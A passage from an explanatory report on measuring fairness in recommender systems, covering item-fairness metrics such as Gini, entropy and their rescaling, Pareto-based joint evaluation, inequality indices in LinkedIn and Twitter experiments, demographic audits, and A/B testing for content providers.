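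Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that several common summaries of group differences exaggerate inequality for this reason. They instead calculate the variance between groups and subtract the part expected from chance. For the groups of ten, chance accounts for all of the expected variance of 0.025, so the corrected figure is zero on average. On a public income dataset, differences between groups that had seemed significant were no longer statistically significant after the correction.

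But the corrected variance doesn't identify the worst-served group. Leaving out small groups doesn't solve the problem either, because it can further marginalise people who are already marginalised, as Lum and colleagues point out. *meval* (2025), a toolbox developed outside recommendation, gives every group's result a confidence interval and highlights groups whose gaps are large and unlikely to be due to chance. A team can also search for the worst-served group in half of its data and measure that group's gap again in the other half. If the group did badly only by chance, most of the gap should disappear.

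*Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) studies how recommenders that learn from users' reactions can serve small groups better. It proves that in the hardest cases, a group's average loss per visit falls only with the square root of its number of visits. A group with a hundredth of another group's visits may therefore lose ten times as much per visit while the system learns what its members like.

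One solution is to pool data, so that a system learns about older women partly from other women and other older people. In Ling and Ziani's simulation based on Goodreads book clubs, the better of two pooling methods was faster than learning about each combination of groups separately. In their simulation based on board game ratings, separate learning worked better. The difference is unsurprising, because they gave members of several book clubs the average tastes of those clubs, whereas each combination of board game fans could have tastes of its own. Before pooling data, a job site would need to check which case better matches its own users.

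## Laboratory tests of item-fairness metrics

A platform can test a fairness metric before relying on it, for example by calculating it for lists whose fairness is already obvious. If a music service recommends the same ten songs to everybody, a metric of fairness to songs should give a score close to its worst, but several published metrics give one close to their best.

Researchers at the University of Copenhagen have published laboratory tests of item-fairness metrics since 2023. They first studied individual fairness to items, then turned to fairness to users. Most metrics of individual item fairness measure it only by how evenly a recommender spreads exposure across its catalogue.

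### Reliability and validity

Fairness is what social scientists call a construct, an idea that nobody can observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Jacobs and Wallach apply the social sciences' standards for measuring constructs to computer systems. Construct reliability means that repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the idea behind it, and they divide it into seven parts. The table gives a question for each part, using the example of a music service. The service wants musicians to have a fair chance, so it measures how evenly it spreads exposure over songs.

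| | A question the team could ask |
|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Do two random samples of users from the same week give nearly the same score? |
| Face validity | Do the lists with the best scores look fair to musicians? |
| Content validity | Does the formula cover everything the team means by a fair chance, such as places near the top? |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with other metrics of the same idea? |
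| Discriminant validity | Does the score stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the length of the songs? |
| Predictive validity | Does a better score go along with more listeners for neglected musicians? |
| Hypothesis validity | If the team expects a system that follows clicks to be less fair, does the score confirm it? |
| Consequential validity | What will people do differently once the company uses the score? |

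Reliability alone is of little use, since a formula that always gives 0.5 is perfectly reliable. Content validity is especially hard to establish because people disagree about what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes over what fairness means.

The Copenhagen group's own checklist is narrower. In 2025, Rampisela and colleagues condensed their findings into five questions for anyone who designs a metric:

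1. Are there inputs for which the formula breaks down, for example because it divides by zero?
2. What range does the score have, and how should people read it?
3. Which inputs produce the lowest and the highest score?
4. How strongly does the score react when the input changes?
5. Does the metric lead to the same conclusion as an existing one?

They call these questions the bare minimum. A metric could pass all five and still leave out what musicians care about, but many published metrics fail at least one.

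### A best score that no list can reach

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, examined eight metrics that consider only exposure. The best known are the Gini index, which is lower when exposure is more equal, and entropy, which is higher:

Gini = Σ (2*j* − *n* − 1) × *x*(*j*) ÷ (*n* × Σ *x*(*j*)), summed over all items

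Entropy = −Σ *p*(*i*) × log *p*(*i*), summed over all items

Here *n* is the number of items and *x*(*j*) is the exposure of the item with the *j*-th lowest exposure. In the simplest version, exposure is the number of lists that contain the item. The share *p*(*i*) is the fraction of all places that go to item *i*. If the logarithm has base *n*, entropy is at most 1.

Suppose a shop sells four items and shows two of them to each of three customers. The six places can't be divided equally among four items, so the Gini index can't reach 0. No item can appear twice in the same list, so one item can't fill all six places and the index can't reach 1.

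| Places for each item | Gini | Rescaled Gini | Entropy | Rescaled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 1 (fairest possible) | 0.17 | 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 3, 3, 0, 0 (least fair possible) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

A Gini of 0.42 looks moderate on a scale from 0 to 1, but here it is close to the worst possible score. Rampisela and colleagues repair this by rescaling the score between the extremes that lists can reach:

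Rescaled score = (score − lowest reachable score) ÷ (highest reachable score − lowest reachable score)

For the middle row, this is (0.42 − 0.17)/(0.50 − 0.17), or 0.75. The list is therefore three quarters of the way to the worst case on the rescaled Gini index, but exactly halfway on rescaled entropy. Rescaling makes the endpoints comparable, but the two metrics still weight inequality differently in between.

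Rescaling matters most for small catalogues. When each list shows *k* of *n* items, the highest possible Gini is 1 − *k*/*n*. An insurer that shows five of its 12 products to each customer can't get a Gini above 0.58. On a music dataset with 2,823 artists and lists of ten, the limit is 0.996, and rescaling changed one recommender's Gini only from 0.885 to 0.884. Rescaling never changes which of two recommenders looks fairer on the same data, but it helps when a team wants to know how fair one system is, or compares catalogues or lists of different sizes.

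A team that introduces rescaling halfway through testing causes metric drift. In the shop, the reported Gini would jump from 0.42 to 0.75 even though every customer still saw the same items.

### Faults with and without a repair

The entropy formula also fails for the list in the middle row. The fourth item gets no places, so its share is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Nearly every recommender leaves out some items, and in the 2023 study the original formula could not be computed for any recommender on any dataset. Summing only over items that appear in at least one list solves the problem. Many programs already do the equivalent by treating 0 × log 0 as 0.

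Coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one list, has a different weakness, which is that it ignores how many places each item gets. It is 75 per cent whether the shop's four items get 2, 2, 2 and 0 places or 3, 2, 1 and 0. The researchers suggest using Jain's index instead, which is the square of the total number of places, divided by *n* times the sum of the squared places per item. Jain's index is 0.75 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. (A similar example in the paper swaps the two Jain scores.) This replaces coverage rather than correcting it, and a team that only wants every item to appear at least once may still prefer coverage.

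Another metric, the fraction of satisfied items, gives any list a perfect score when there are more items than places. It divides the number of places by the number of items, rounds down, and counts an item as satisfied if it gets at least that many places. Suppose the shop has six items and shows the same two to all three customers, filling six places. Each item should get one place, so two of the six are satisfied and the score is 33 per cent. If the shop adds a seventh item but keeps the same recommendations, six divided by seven rounds down to zero. Every item then counts as satisfied, including the five that nobody sees, and the score is 100 per cent. Rampisela and colleagues see no way to fix this, because changing the threshold would make it a different metric.

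They also found no general way to repair the position-discounted Gini index. When there are more places than items, nobody has a formula for the fairest achievable score, and searching all possible lists would take far too long. A problem with metrics that require similar items to get similar exposure is that the score depends on how the software represents the items. For example, if one item gets two places and two others get one each, whether the lists count as fair depends on which two items the software represents as similar.

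One metric gave a score of 0.00097 to all seven recommenders on the music dataset, including one that recommended only the most popular artists. The metric compares the exposure each item gets from each user with what it would get from random lists. Every list has exactly one first place, one second place and so on, so the differences add up to the same total whichever items fill those places. The metric works only when users get several rounds of recommendations.

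### Do the exposure metrics agree?

The 2023 experiments used six datasets, covering music, films, books and three categories of Amazon products. The seven recommenders ranged from the popularity list to neural networks. The fairest recommender on the music data had rescaled scores of 0.13 for Jain's index, 0.23 for satisfied items, 0.68 for coverage and 0.76 for entropy. All four scores run from 0 (least fair) to 1 (fairest), so the same lists look very unfair by some metrics and reasonably fair by others.

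The metrics agreed much better on the order of the recommenders. Kendall's τ was between 0.71 and 1 for most pairs of metrics on the music data. Seven recommenders form 21 pairs, and a τ of 0.71 means that two metrics order three of those pairs differently. A team that only wants to know which version is fairer can therefore often use any of these metrics. A threshold such as "at least 0.7" is meaningful only for the specific metric it was set for.

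To find out why the scores differ so much, the researchers built artificial lists for 1,000 users from a set of 10,000 items. At first, every user got the same ten items. The researchers then replaced these one position at a time, starting from the bottom of each list, with items that suited the user and that nobody else had. By the end, each item appeared exactly once across all the lists.

One step before the end, every user still had the same item in first place, while the other nine places were split almost equally among items. Coverage and rescaled entropy were about 0.9, but Jain's index was only 0.01, because it squares the number of places each item gets and one item had 1,000. Whether these lists are nearly fair or very unfair depends on how much that one item matters. Under the logarithmic discount, it gets 22 per cent of all attention, and none of the three scores reflects this.

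### Metrics that include relevance

Equal exposure for all items is a strange target if some of them suit nobody. Other metrics therefore compare exposure with relevance. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, tested nine of them on four datasets, using four recommenders with and without a re-ranking step for fairness. One of the simpler metrics is the inequity of amortised attention (IAA). For a single round of recommendations, it is

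IAA = average over all pairs of user and item of |exposure − relevance|

Exposure falls in equal steps from 1 at the first position in the list to 0 at the last, and is also 0 for items outside the list. Relevance is 1 if the item suits the user and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 should mean perfect fairness.

Suppose there are 1,000 items, one of which suits the user, and the list has ten places. The exposures in the list add up to 5. If the suitable item is in first place, it adds nothing to the metric's total and the other nine add 4, so IAA is 4/1,000, or 0.004. If the list leaves out the suitable item, the ten wrong items add 5 and the missing one adds 1, so IAA is 0.006. The best and worst possible lists both look almost perfectly fair, because the metric averages over hundreds of items that are neither suitable nor in the list.

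IAA also hardly measures equality between items. In the example, the nine unsuitable items contribute 4 whether all users get the same nine or each user gets different ones. On the music data, IAA was 0.004 for all eight combinations of recommender and re-ranking, although their nDCG ranged from 0.10 to 0.26.

Two related metrics count the items that are at least 10 per cent better or worse off than under random ranking. Their original formulas can divide by zero, because they divide an item's benefit by its benefit under random ranking, and both are zero if the item suits no user in the test data. Rampisela and colleagues first rearranged the comparison to avoid the division. But zero is both at least 1.1 times zero and at most 0.9 times zero, so such an item would count as both better off and worse off. They therefore also excluded these items.

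The nine metrics fell into three clusters. Three, including IAA, mostly ranked recommenders by accuracy. Four mostly ranked them as the exposure metrics did, and the two that count better-off and worse-off items matched neither ranking consistently. Rankings from the first cluster were often nearly the reverse of those from the second. For the same film recommendations, one metric gave scores of 0.91 to 0.99, another 0.22 to 0.27 and a third almost exactly 0, although 0 is the fairest score for all three.

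The researchers repeated the experiment with artificial lists. Five metrics stayed between 0 and 0.0015 as the lists went from almost useless and very unequal to perfectly suitable and equal. Individual fairness disparity, which compares pairs of items, even got worse. When some suitable items enter the lists, the gap between them and the suitable items still outside grows, which the metric counts as unfairness.

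The paper recommends measuring fairness and relevance separately. This seems right for most teams, since a metric that ranks recommenders by accuracy adds little to nDCG, and one that follows the Gini index adds little to that index. But a team with two scores still has to choose between a more accurate system and a fairer one.

### Distance to the Pareto frontier

Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, proposed a way to combine the two scores. A combination of relevance and fairness is Pareto-optimal if no other set of lists improves one without making the other worse. All such combinations together form the Pareto frontier. The method estimates it from recorded data:

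1. It gives each user the items they really chose later, and fills any remaining places with the items that have the least exposure.
2. It replaces the most exposed item in one user's list with a neglected one, starting where this should cost the least relevance, and calculates both scores again.
3. It repeats this until exposure is as equal as possible. The best combinations along the way form the frontier.
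4. It picks a reference point on the frontier, which is halfway along if fairness and relevance matter equally.
5. A recommender's score is the straight-line distance between its own two scores and the reference point, so lower is better.

Suppose the reference point has a relevance of 0.9 and a fairness of 0.8.

| Recommender | Relevance | Fairness | Average | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
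| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

A ranks first by the average, although it recommends almost nothing suitable, because it is very fair. B ranks first by the distance, because squaring the differences makes one large shortfall count more than two moderate ones. But C also ranks above A by the distance, although C is less fair and no more relevant. This happens because A's fairness exceeds the reference point, and the formula counts the excess as an error. Teams using the method should check for such cases.

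In an October 2026 follow-up, *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues first checked whether the estimated frontier matches the true one. Finding the true frontier requires searching every possible set of recommendations, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from 100 for a single user. They therefore used tiny samples with two to five users and four or five items. They took 100 samples from each of six datasets, and in each dataset at least 93 of the 100 estimated frontiers matched the true one exactly. This is reassuring, but the same check can't be run on a full dataset.

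Rampisela and colleagues also compared the distance with a simple average of fairness and relevance. The best recommender differed between the two measures in 29 per cent of cases, and in 74 per cent with artificial recommenders whose relevance ranged evenly from zero to the maximum. They advise against the average because of this disagreement. However, the disagreement doesn't show which measure is better, and a team that gives every point of fairness and relevance equal weight might reasonably prefer the average.

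Neither the distance nor the average helps much when all the recommenders are inaccurate. On a dataset of short videos, nDCG ranged only from 0.009 to 0.038, while entropy ranged from 0.42 to 0.98. With these two metrics, both joint scores were in effect fairness scores, and the recommender that ranked first on both had an nDCG of 0.011, less than a third of the best.

### Gini and entropy in a recent paper

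The corrections have been public since 2023, but researchers can still publish without using them. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a small add-on that adjusts a finished recommender's scores to give providers more equal exposure. The paper reports Gini and entropy for providers but doesn't rescale the entropy. The table shows its results for the original recommender, and the last column divides entropy by the highest value possible for that number of providers.

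| Dataset | Providers | Gini | Entropy | Entropy ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 196 | 0.73 | 6.08 | 0.80 |
| Amazon films and television | 77 | 0.77 | 4.55 | 0.73 |
| RateBeer (beer reviews) | 1,645 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 0.65 |

Exposure is most equal on RateBeer when measured by raw entropy but least equal when measured by Gini. Raw entropy is higher there partly because RateBeer has more providers, and dividing it by its maximum possible value removes the contradiction. The paper's main conclusions don't depend on this, because the paper compares methods within each dataset. The Copenhagen formulas would also need changes to work for providers, because they assume that an item appears at most once per list, whereas one provider can fill several places.

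Rescaling can't remove every contradiction in these results. On the film and television data, an older re-ranking method called ElasticRank lowered the Gini index from 0.77 to 0.69, which indicates more equal exposure. But entropy fell from 4.55 to 3.71 and the standard deviation of exposure divided by its average doubled, which both indicate less equal exposure. Probably a few providers gained very large shares while exposure became more equal among the rest. The result would look like an improvement in a paper that reported only Gini. One example doesn't show how common either problem is, but both are easy to check for when a paper reports more than one metric.

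### What a company needs from a metric

The Copenhagen tests check whether a formula behaves sensibly. In *What Matters in a Measure?* (2024), Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, who work on search at Microsoft, argue that companies also need a metric to be affordable, robust to sampling variation, possible to debug and safe to optimize for. They write about the quality of search results, but the same requirements apply to item fairness.

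A metric that works well in a laboratory can be too slow to use on a large catalogue. One of the nine relevance-aware metrics compares every item with every other and took Rampisela and colleagues about half an hour to compute on the larger datasets, the biggest of which had about 10,000 items. A catalogue of a million items has 10,000 times as many pairs, so the same calculation would take about seven months unless the company found a shortcut or used far more computers.

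Measuring coverage on a sample of users can seriously understate it. Suppose a service has 100,000 items and shows each user ten at random, which is as equal as a system can reasonably be. Among 100,000 users, almost every item appears at least once. If the team checks only 1,000 users, there are 10,000 places to fill and coverage falls to about 10 per cent. Rescaled coverage, which takes the number of places into account, would be about 95 per cent. Rescaling is therefore useful for large catalogues too if the team works with samples.

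Debugging means tracing a bad score to its cause. If the Gini index rises overnight, a team can't tell from the number alone whether a few hits gained exposure or a whole genre lost it. The team can find out with fairly little effort if it saves every item's exposure along with the score.

The last requirement concerns what people do to improve the score. Coverage is a risky target because it is easy to raise. A service with a million users and ten places per user could put each of its 100,000 items last in a different user's list. This would take 1 per cent of the places and raise coverage to 100 per cent, but hardly anyone would notice the neglected items.

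### From items to people

Unfairness can harm only the people behind the items, and equal exposure for items may be very unequal for these providers. If a record company has 1,000 songs on a service and an independent musician has one, equal exposure for each song gives the company 1,000 times as much exposure as the musician. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding up exposure for each provider, but the Copenhagen tests treat every item separately.

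The experiments with artificial lists also assume that more equal exposure is better, and test whether metric scores improve as exposure becomes more equal. Smith's focus groups suggest that this assumption is not always true, since dating app users often wanted less exposure to the wrong people. A Gini index that passed every laboratory test could therefore improve even as more of these users received abuse.

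Recorded data can't show what providers gain from exposure, even when they want it. The tests therefore provide little evidence about predictive or consequential validity. An outside reviewer's recalculation of a company's score, as in the settlement over Meta's housing advertisements, doesn't provide that evidence either. To get it, a platform would have to change its recommendations and then track sellers' income or musicians' audiences.

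## Inequality measures in live experiments at LinkedIn and Twitter

Platforms usually run an A/B test to learn how a change affects people, as LinkedIn did for its candidate search. Most A/B tests compare averages, such as visits per member, but an average can rise because everybody visits a little more or because a few people visit much more. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes how LinkedIn began to distinguish these cases. For every experiment, the company checked whether the new version would raise total engagement and whether it would concentrate engagement, for instance by increasing the share of the most active 1 per cent of members.

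### The Atkinson index

The top 1% share is the engagement of the most active 1 per cent divided by everybody's engagement. It is easy to explain, but it ignores how the other 99 per cent divide the rest. For its calculations, LinkedIn chose the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare incomes and which covers the whole population:

Atkinson index = 1 − (average of *x*^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε)) ÷ average of *x*

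Here *x* is a member's value, such as visits per week. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much weight the least active members get, which the Gini index doesn't let you adjust. When ε is 0.5, the formula becomes 1 − (average of √*x*)² ÷ average of *x*. The index is 0 if all members have the same value, and it rises as engagement becomes more unequal.

Suppose five members visit 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 times. The square roots of these counts average 1.29, and squaring that gives 1.66. The average number of visits is 2, so the index is 1 − 1.66/2, or 0.17. If a new feature makes the fifth member visit 11 times, the index rises to 0.29.

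| Visits | Total | Top member's share | Atkinson index | Total × (1 − index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 10 | 60% | 0.17 | 8.3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | 15 | 73% | 0.29 | 10.7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 20% | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 20% | 0 | 10.0 |

The example shows why an index is useful. The 50 per cent rise in average visits looks like a success, but four of the five members gained nothing from the feature. The example also shows the main objection to an index, since it got worse although nobody lost. Going from the first row to the third would be levelling down, because it would make the index perfect by driving away the most active member.

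The last column addresses both problems. Saint-Jacques and colleagues value a distribution at its total times (1 − index), so a higher index lowers the value. This value always rises when somebody gains and nobody loses. The index alone therefore seems better suited to deciding which experiments need a closer look than which features to launch.

The size of the discount depends on ε. At 0.5, the second row is worth more than two visits each, but at 0.7 it would be worth only 9.5. LinkedIn suggests setting ε by asking decision-makers what they would give up for more equality. In one of its questions, a company expects a million sessions a week, 95 per cent of them from the more active half of its users. The decision-maker gives the lowest number of sessions they would accept if that half's share fell to 70 per cent. An answer of 900,000 implies an ε of about 0.2, and 750,000 implies about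 0.5.

The paper adds that if an experiment raises the index by 0.01, a person with this ε would rather give up 1 per cent of sessions than launch the feature. This is accurate only when the index is close to 0 and the total doesn't change. If the index is 0.5, a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing 2 per cent of sessions.

### A year of experiments at LinkedIn

Every month, LinkedIn analysed all its experiments and picked those that most increased or reduced inequality. A core team asked the people behind each one what they had intended, showed them the result and discussed what to do next. After more than a year and thousands of experiments, the team found that many effects were unintended. The table lists some of the changes it flagged.

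| Change | Inequality of engagement | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| One or two push notifications in a new member's first week | Fell | It helped the members most likely to leave |
| Bundling notifications, such as one for ten likes | Fell | It mainly affected the most active members |
| A better app for slow connections | Fell | It helped people with slow phones or networks |
| Instant notifications about new jobs | Fell | People with weak networks hear about fewer jobs from contacts |
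| Promoting a particular feature | Rose | Not given, and LinkedIn cancelled the change |

The last change had seemed harmless because it didn't affect the average use of other features. This case is probably the best argument for LinkedIn's approach, since an ordinary A/B test would have missed the problem. The bundled notifications are a weaker success. They may have made the site more pleasant, but the index would also fall if they only made active members visit less.

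LinkedIn multiplied its published figures for the job notifications by a secret random number. If it used the same number for every figure, engagement rose about two and a half times as much among poorly connected members as among well-connected ones. The feature appears to be InstaJob, whose algorithm had underrated men in Yu and Saint-Jacques's outcome test. A feature can therefore reduce inequality between members and still score one gender unfairly.

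An inequality index can also mislead when an experiment covers only some members. Suppose eight members visit once a week, one visits 4 times and one visits 9 times. A feature for the two most active members raises the 4 visits to 9. The index falls from 0.04 to 0 between those two, but rises from 0.20 to 0.25 across all ten. LinkedIn therefore also estimates how inequality across the whole site would change if everyone in the target group got the feature.

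### Alerts about groups

The Atkinson index doesn't show who falls behind. Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, describe a later LinkedIn system that sends alerts about specified groups, such as women and men. It uses the DER statistic (deviation from equal representation), which for *k* groups is

DER = *k*/(*k* − 1) × Σ (group's average ÷ sum of all groups' averages − 1/*k*)²

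DER is 0 if the groups have equal averages and 1 if only one group has any engagement. For two groups, it is the square of the difference between their shares. Suppose a site has equal numbers of women and men, and women account for 40 of 100 job views. DER is (0.6 − 0.4)², or 0.04. A new feature adds 18 views by women and 22 by men. Women now have 58 of 140 views, or 41 per cent, and DER falls to 0.03. By this measure the feature reduced inequality, although the gap between women and men grew from 20 views to 24.

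LinkedIn runs hundreds of A/B tests a day, so some will seem to affect a group by chance. To avoid false alarms, the system divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. In simulations of 1,000 tests, where about 5 per cent really affected the groups differently, this correction produced no false alarms but missed about a quarter of the real differences.

The paper's case study is a 2021 initiative to make LinkedIn more valuable to members, which included over 100 experiments. LinkedIn excluded 2 per cent of members from every experiment to measure the combined effect. In late October and early November, comparing these members with the rest triggered an alert. Job and page views had risen overall, but the gap between women and men had widened.

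The team then used a causal tree, an algorithm that searches for groups that respond differently to a change. It considered 15 characteristics, including country, gender and number of connections. Men who had been inactive visited more often because of the initiative, while inactive women visited less. Among active members, the effect was similar for women and men. By January 2022 the effect on the gap had faded, perhaps because of later changes, although the estimates still pointed in the same direction. (The paper's formula gives a positive number when a change widens the gap, but the case study treats a negative number as widening it.)

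Keeping some members out of all the experiments can reveal a problem too small to notice in any single one, but it doesn't show which of the more than 100 experiments caused the problem.

### Twitter's search for a measure without labels

An alert about women and men requires gender data. Twitter, now called X, didn't generally collect data on race, and many companies avoid collecting demographic data for privacy or legal reasons. Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, mostly Twitter researchers, point out in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (2022) that guessing people's groups carries its own risks. As on job sites, a fairness test of one model can also miss the final outcome. The researchers therefore compared inequality measures that need only each Twitter author's total.

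The Twitter study used data on more than 100 million authors who tweeted in August 2021. The top 1 per cent got over 70 per cent of every kind of engagement, from views to retweets. Some measures don't work when inequality is this extreme. For example, economists often divide the income of the richest 20 per cent by that of the poorest 20 per cent, but at least 20 per cent of authors got no likes, so the same ratio for likes would mean dividing by zero.

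The researchers preferred the share of the top 1 per cent or another top percentage. It was stable between samples, differed clearly between types of engagement and was easy for non-experts to understand. The Atkinson index was also stable but harder to interpret.

The measures also helped locate the source of inequality. Views of tweets from accounts that a reader didn't follow were more concentrated than views of tweets from followed accounts, especially among authors with few followers. This doesn't prove that the algorithm caused the difference, because the network's structure also affects whose tweets the algorithm can suggest.

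Including authors whom nobody saw can change the score. Adding five authors with no views to the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 raises the Atkinson index from 0.17 to 0.58. This makes it hard to compare Twitter's figures with those from outside audits. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X during the US election, reports an average Gini index above 0.45 for recommendations from accounts that users didn't follow. Twitter's Gini figures were above 0.95, but they included authors with no views, whom outside auditors usually can't count.

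### Does less inequality mean smaller group gaps?

Inequality between individuals can fall without inequality between groups falling. Suppose two women get 1 and 5 likes and two men get 5 and 9. If the women's likes change to 3 each and the men's to 7 each, overall inequality falls, but the women still average 3 likes and the men 7.

Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, analyzed 269 million tweets from 2021 by about 175,000 Twitter users whose accounts other researchers had matched to US voter records. For each day, they calculated how unequally likes and retweets were distributed among these users and how much the averages differed between demographic groups.

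On days with more overall inequality, the gaps by gender, race and age tended to be larger. The correlation between overall inequality and the average gap reached 0.61 for single characteristics and 0.78 for pairs, such as race and gender. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the days in the same order. Correlations with the gap between the highest and lowest group were weaker, and the correlation for political views was not significant. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, also found a positive relationship between overall inequality and unfairness to groups in a model of social networks.

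There is only fairly weak evidence that reducing inequality would help groups, as the study's title suggests. Part of the correlation probably comes from viral tweets. If 1,000 authors in a group average 10 likes a day and one of them gets 50,000 extra, the group's average that day rises to 60. Overall inequality and the gap between groups both rise, even if Twitter treats the groups alike. This would also help explain why the correlations are stronger for pairs of characteristics, since those groups are smaller. The measure of the average gap also doubles if everyone gets twice as many likes, so busy days can look less fair.

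Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation, and recommend A/B tests. Lazovich and colleagues had already warned that inequality measures can't replace comparisons between groups. A company without demographic data can still use inequality measures to find changes worth investigating, but it shouldn't report a lower share for the top 1% as evidence of racial fairness.

### Two ways to study groups without platform labels

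Twitter also looked for racial bias without knowing any user's race. Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022), in *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, assigned tens of millions of US users to counties by where they logged in and compared the results with census data. To account for audience size and activity, they calculated

Normalised views = unique views ÷ ((1 + tweets) × (1 + followers))

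An author with 9 tweets, 99 followers and 500 views therefore scores 0.5. The researchers called authors "amplified" if they scored above the US median, then tested whether the share of amplified authors in a county was related to the county's racial make-up.

In counties where the White share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, the share of amplified authors was about 1.5 points lower when counties were weighted by their number of Twitter users, and 0.7 points lower when they were weighted equally. In counties where the Black share was 10 points higher, the share of amplified authors was 0.5 to 0.6 points higher. The paper describes the relationship with the Black share as not significant, but its confidence intervals exclude zero.

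These figures are weak evidence about individuals. In a county with many Black residents and many amplified authors, all the amplified authors could be White. The researchers also didn't separate cities from rural areas, which differ in racial makeup and Twitter use. If past recommendations helped one group gain more followers, dividing by followers removes that advantage from the result.

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had stated their demographics in a survey, so they did not have to guess demographics from counties. They repeatedly asked three older language models to recommend 10 posts out of 100, varying the instructions and the information about each post's author and popularity.

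Group gaps appeared even when the models were given only the text of the posts. On average, the share of recommended posts written by authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher than their share of rejected posts. For Black authors, the share of recommended posts was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower than the share of rejected posts, depending on the model. A likely reason for the age gap is that the models were more likely to recommend posts about news and social issues, which made up 49 per cent of posts by the oldest authors and 15 per cent of posts by those aged 18 to 24.

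Adding likes and follower counts generally widened the gaps, while adding the post authors' demographics changed little. Hiding race or age from a model therefore doesn't guarantee that groups get equal visibility. Instructions that asked for controversial posts produced the largest gaps.

Controlling for topic, length, tone and similar features shrank the statistically significant associations with demographics by a median of 33 per cent, so content explained only part of the differences. A platform that adopted this correction halfway through testing would report smaller gaps without changing any recommendations. Whether the correction is appropriate depends on whether a preference for news justifies showing some people's posts less often. The experiment had no personalisation or feedback loop, so gaps in a real feed may be larger or smaller.

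### Why ordinary A/B tests miss effects on providers

LinkedIn's index works well for members' own visits because each member gets only one version of the site. Providers are harder to study because both halves of the audience see them. For example, a video site might give half its viewers a ranking that favours small creators. It could count the views each half gives a creator, but it couldn't cleanly measure whether the ranking encourages small creators to post more, because every creator reacts to the combined audience.

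Dividing the creators instead makes the two groups compete for the same views. Suppose 100 creators share 1,000 views equally, and the site boosts half of them. If the boosted creators get 600 views and the others 400, the boost seems to increase views by 50 per cent. But if the site boosted everyone, each creator would still get 10 views.

One solution is to divide the network into clusters and give everyone in a cluster the same version. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes LinkedIn tests that did this with groups of people around individual members. But there are far fewer clusters than people, so the tests can miss small effects.

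Another solution is to divide both creators and viewers into groups, and to show each group of viewers only the creators in its own group. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect of this at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. All viewers had the same algorithm, but one group could see new content from only 10 per cent of creators and another from 70 per cent. The first group spent 12.3 per cent less time on new content because it had fewer good posts to choose from. In a normal A/B test, this effect is the same for both versions and largely cancels out, but the test still measures the change on a worse service than the real one.

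A third approach keeps all the items in one list and ranks each according to its own group's version. Facebook Marketplace did this with only a small fraction of sellers, such as 1 per cent, so that two items rarely needed the same place. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace*, extended the idea to larger groups at LinkedIn with a method called UniCoRn. In its most accurate version, it works as follows:

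1. Both the old and the new model rank all the items. Suppose the old order is A, B, C, D and the new one is D, C, B, A.
2. Each item gets the rank from its own group's model. If A and C belong to the old version, they should be in places 1 and 3. If B and D belong to the new one, they should be in places 3 and 1.
3. The method sorts the items by these ranks and breaks ties at random. A and D share the first two places in random order, and B and C share the last two.

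*Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ba, 2023) shows that random tie-breaking can be biased when the groups differ in size. If only 5 per cent of items get the new version, those items rarely reach their correct places near the top. It proposes giving the smaller group a higher chance of winning a tie. UniCoRn also can't show whether a new version makes viewers spend more time on the site, because every viewer in the test sees a mixture of both versions.

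LinkedIn used a version of UniCoRn that needs less computation to test a change in how it suggests new contacts. The old method counted the connections a person had in common with the viewer, which favoured people with large networks. The new method used the proportion of the person's connections that they had in common with the viewer. People in the new method's group visited LinkedIn 0.57 per cent more often. Nandy and colleagues report only this average, so it isn't clear whether people with small networks gained the most. LinkedIn could find out by comparing the Atkinson index of visits in the two groups.

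## Meta's housing advertisements: a metric set by legal settlement

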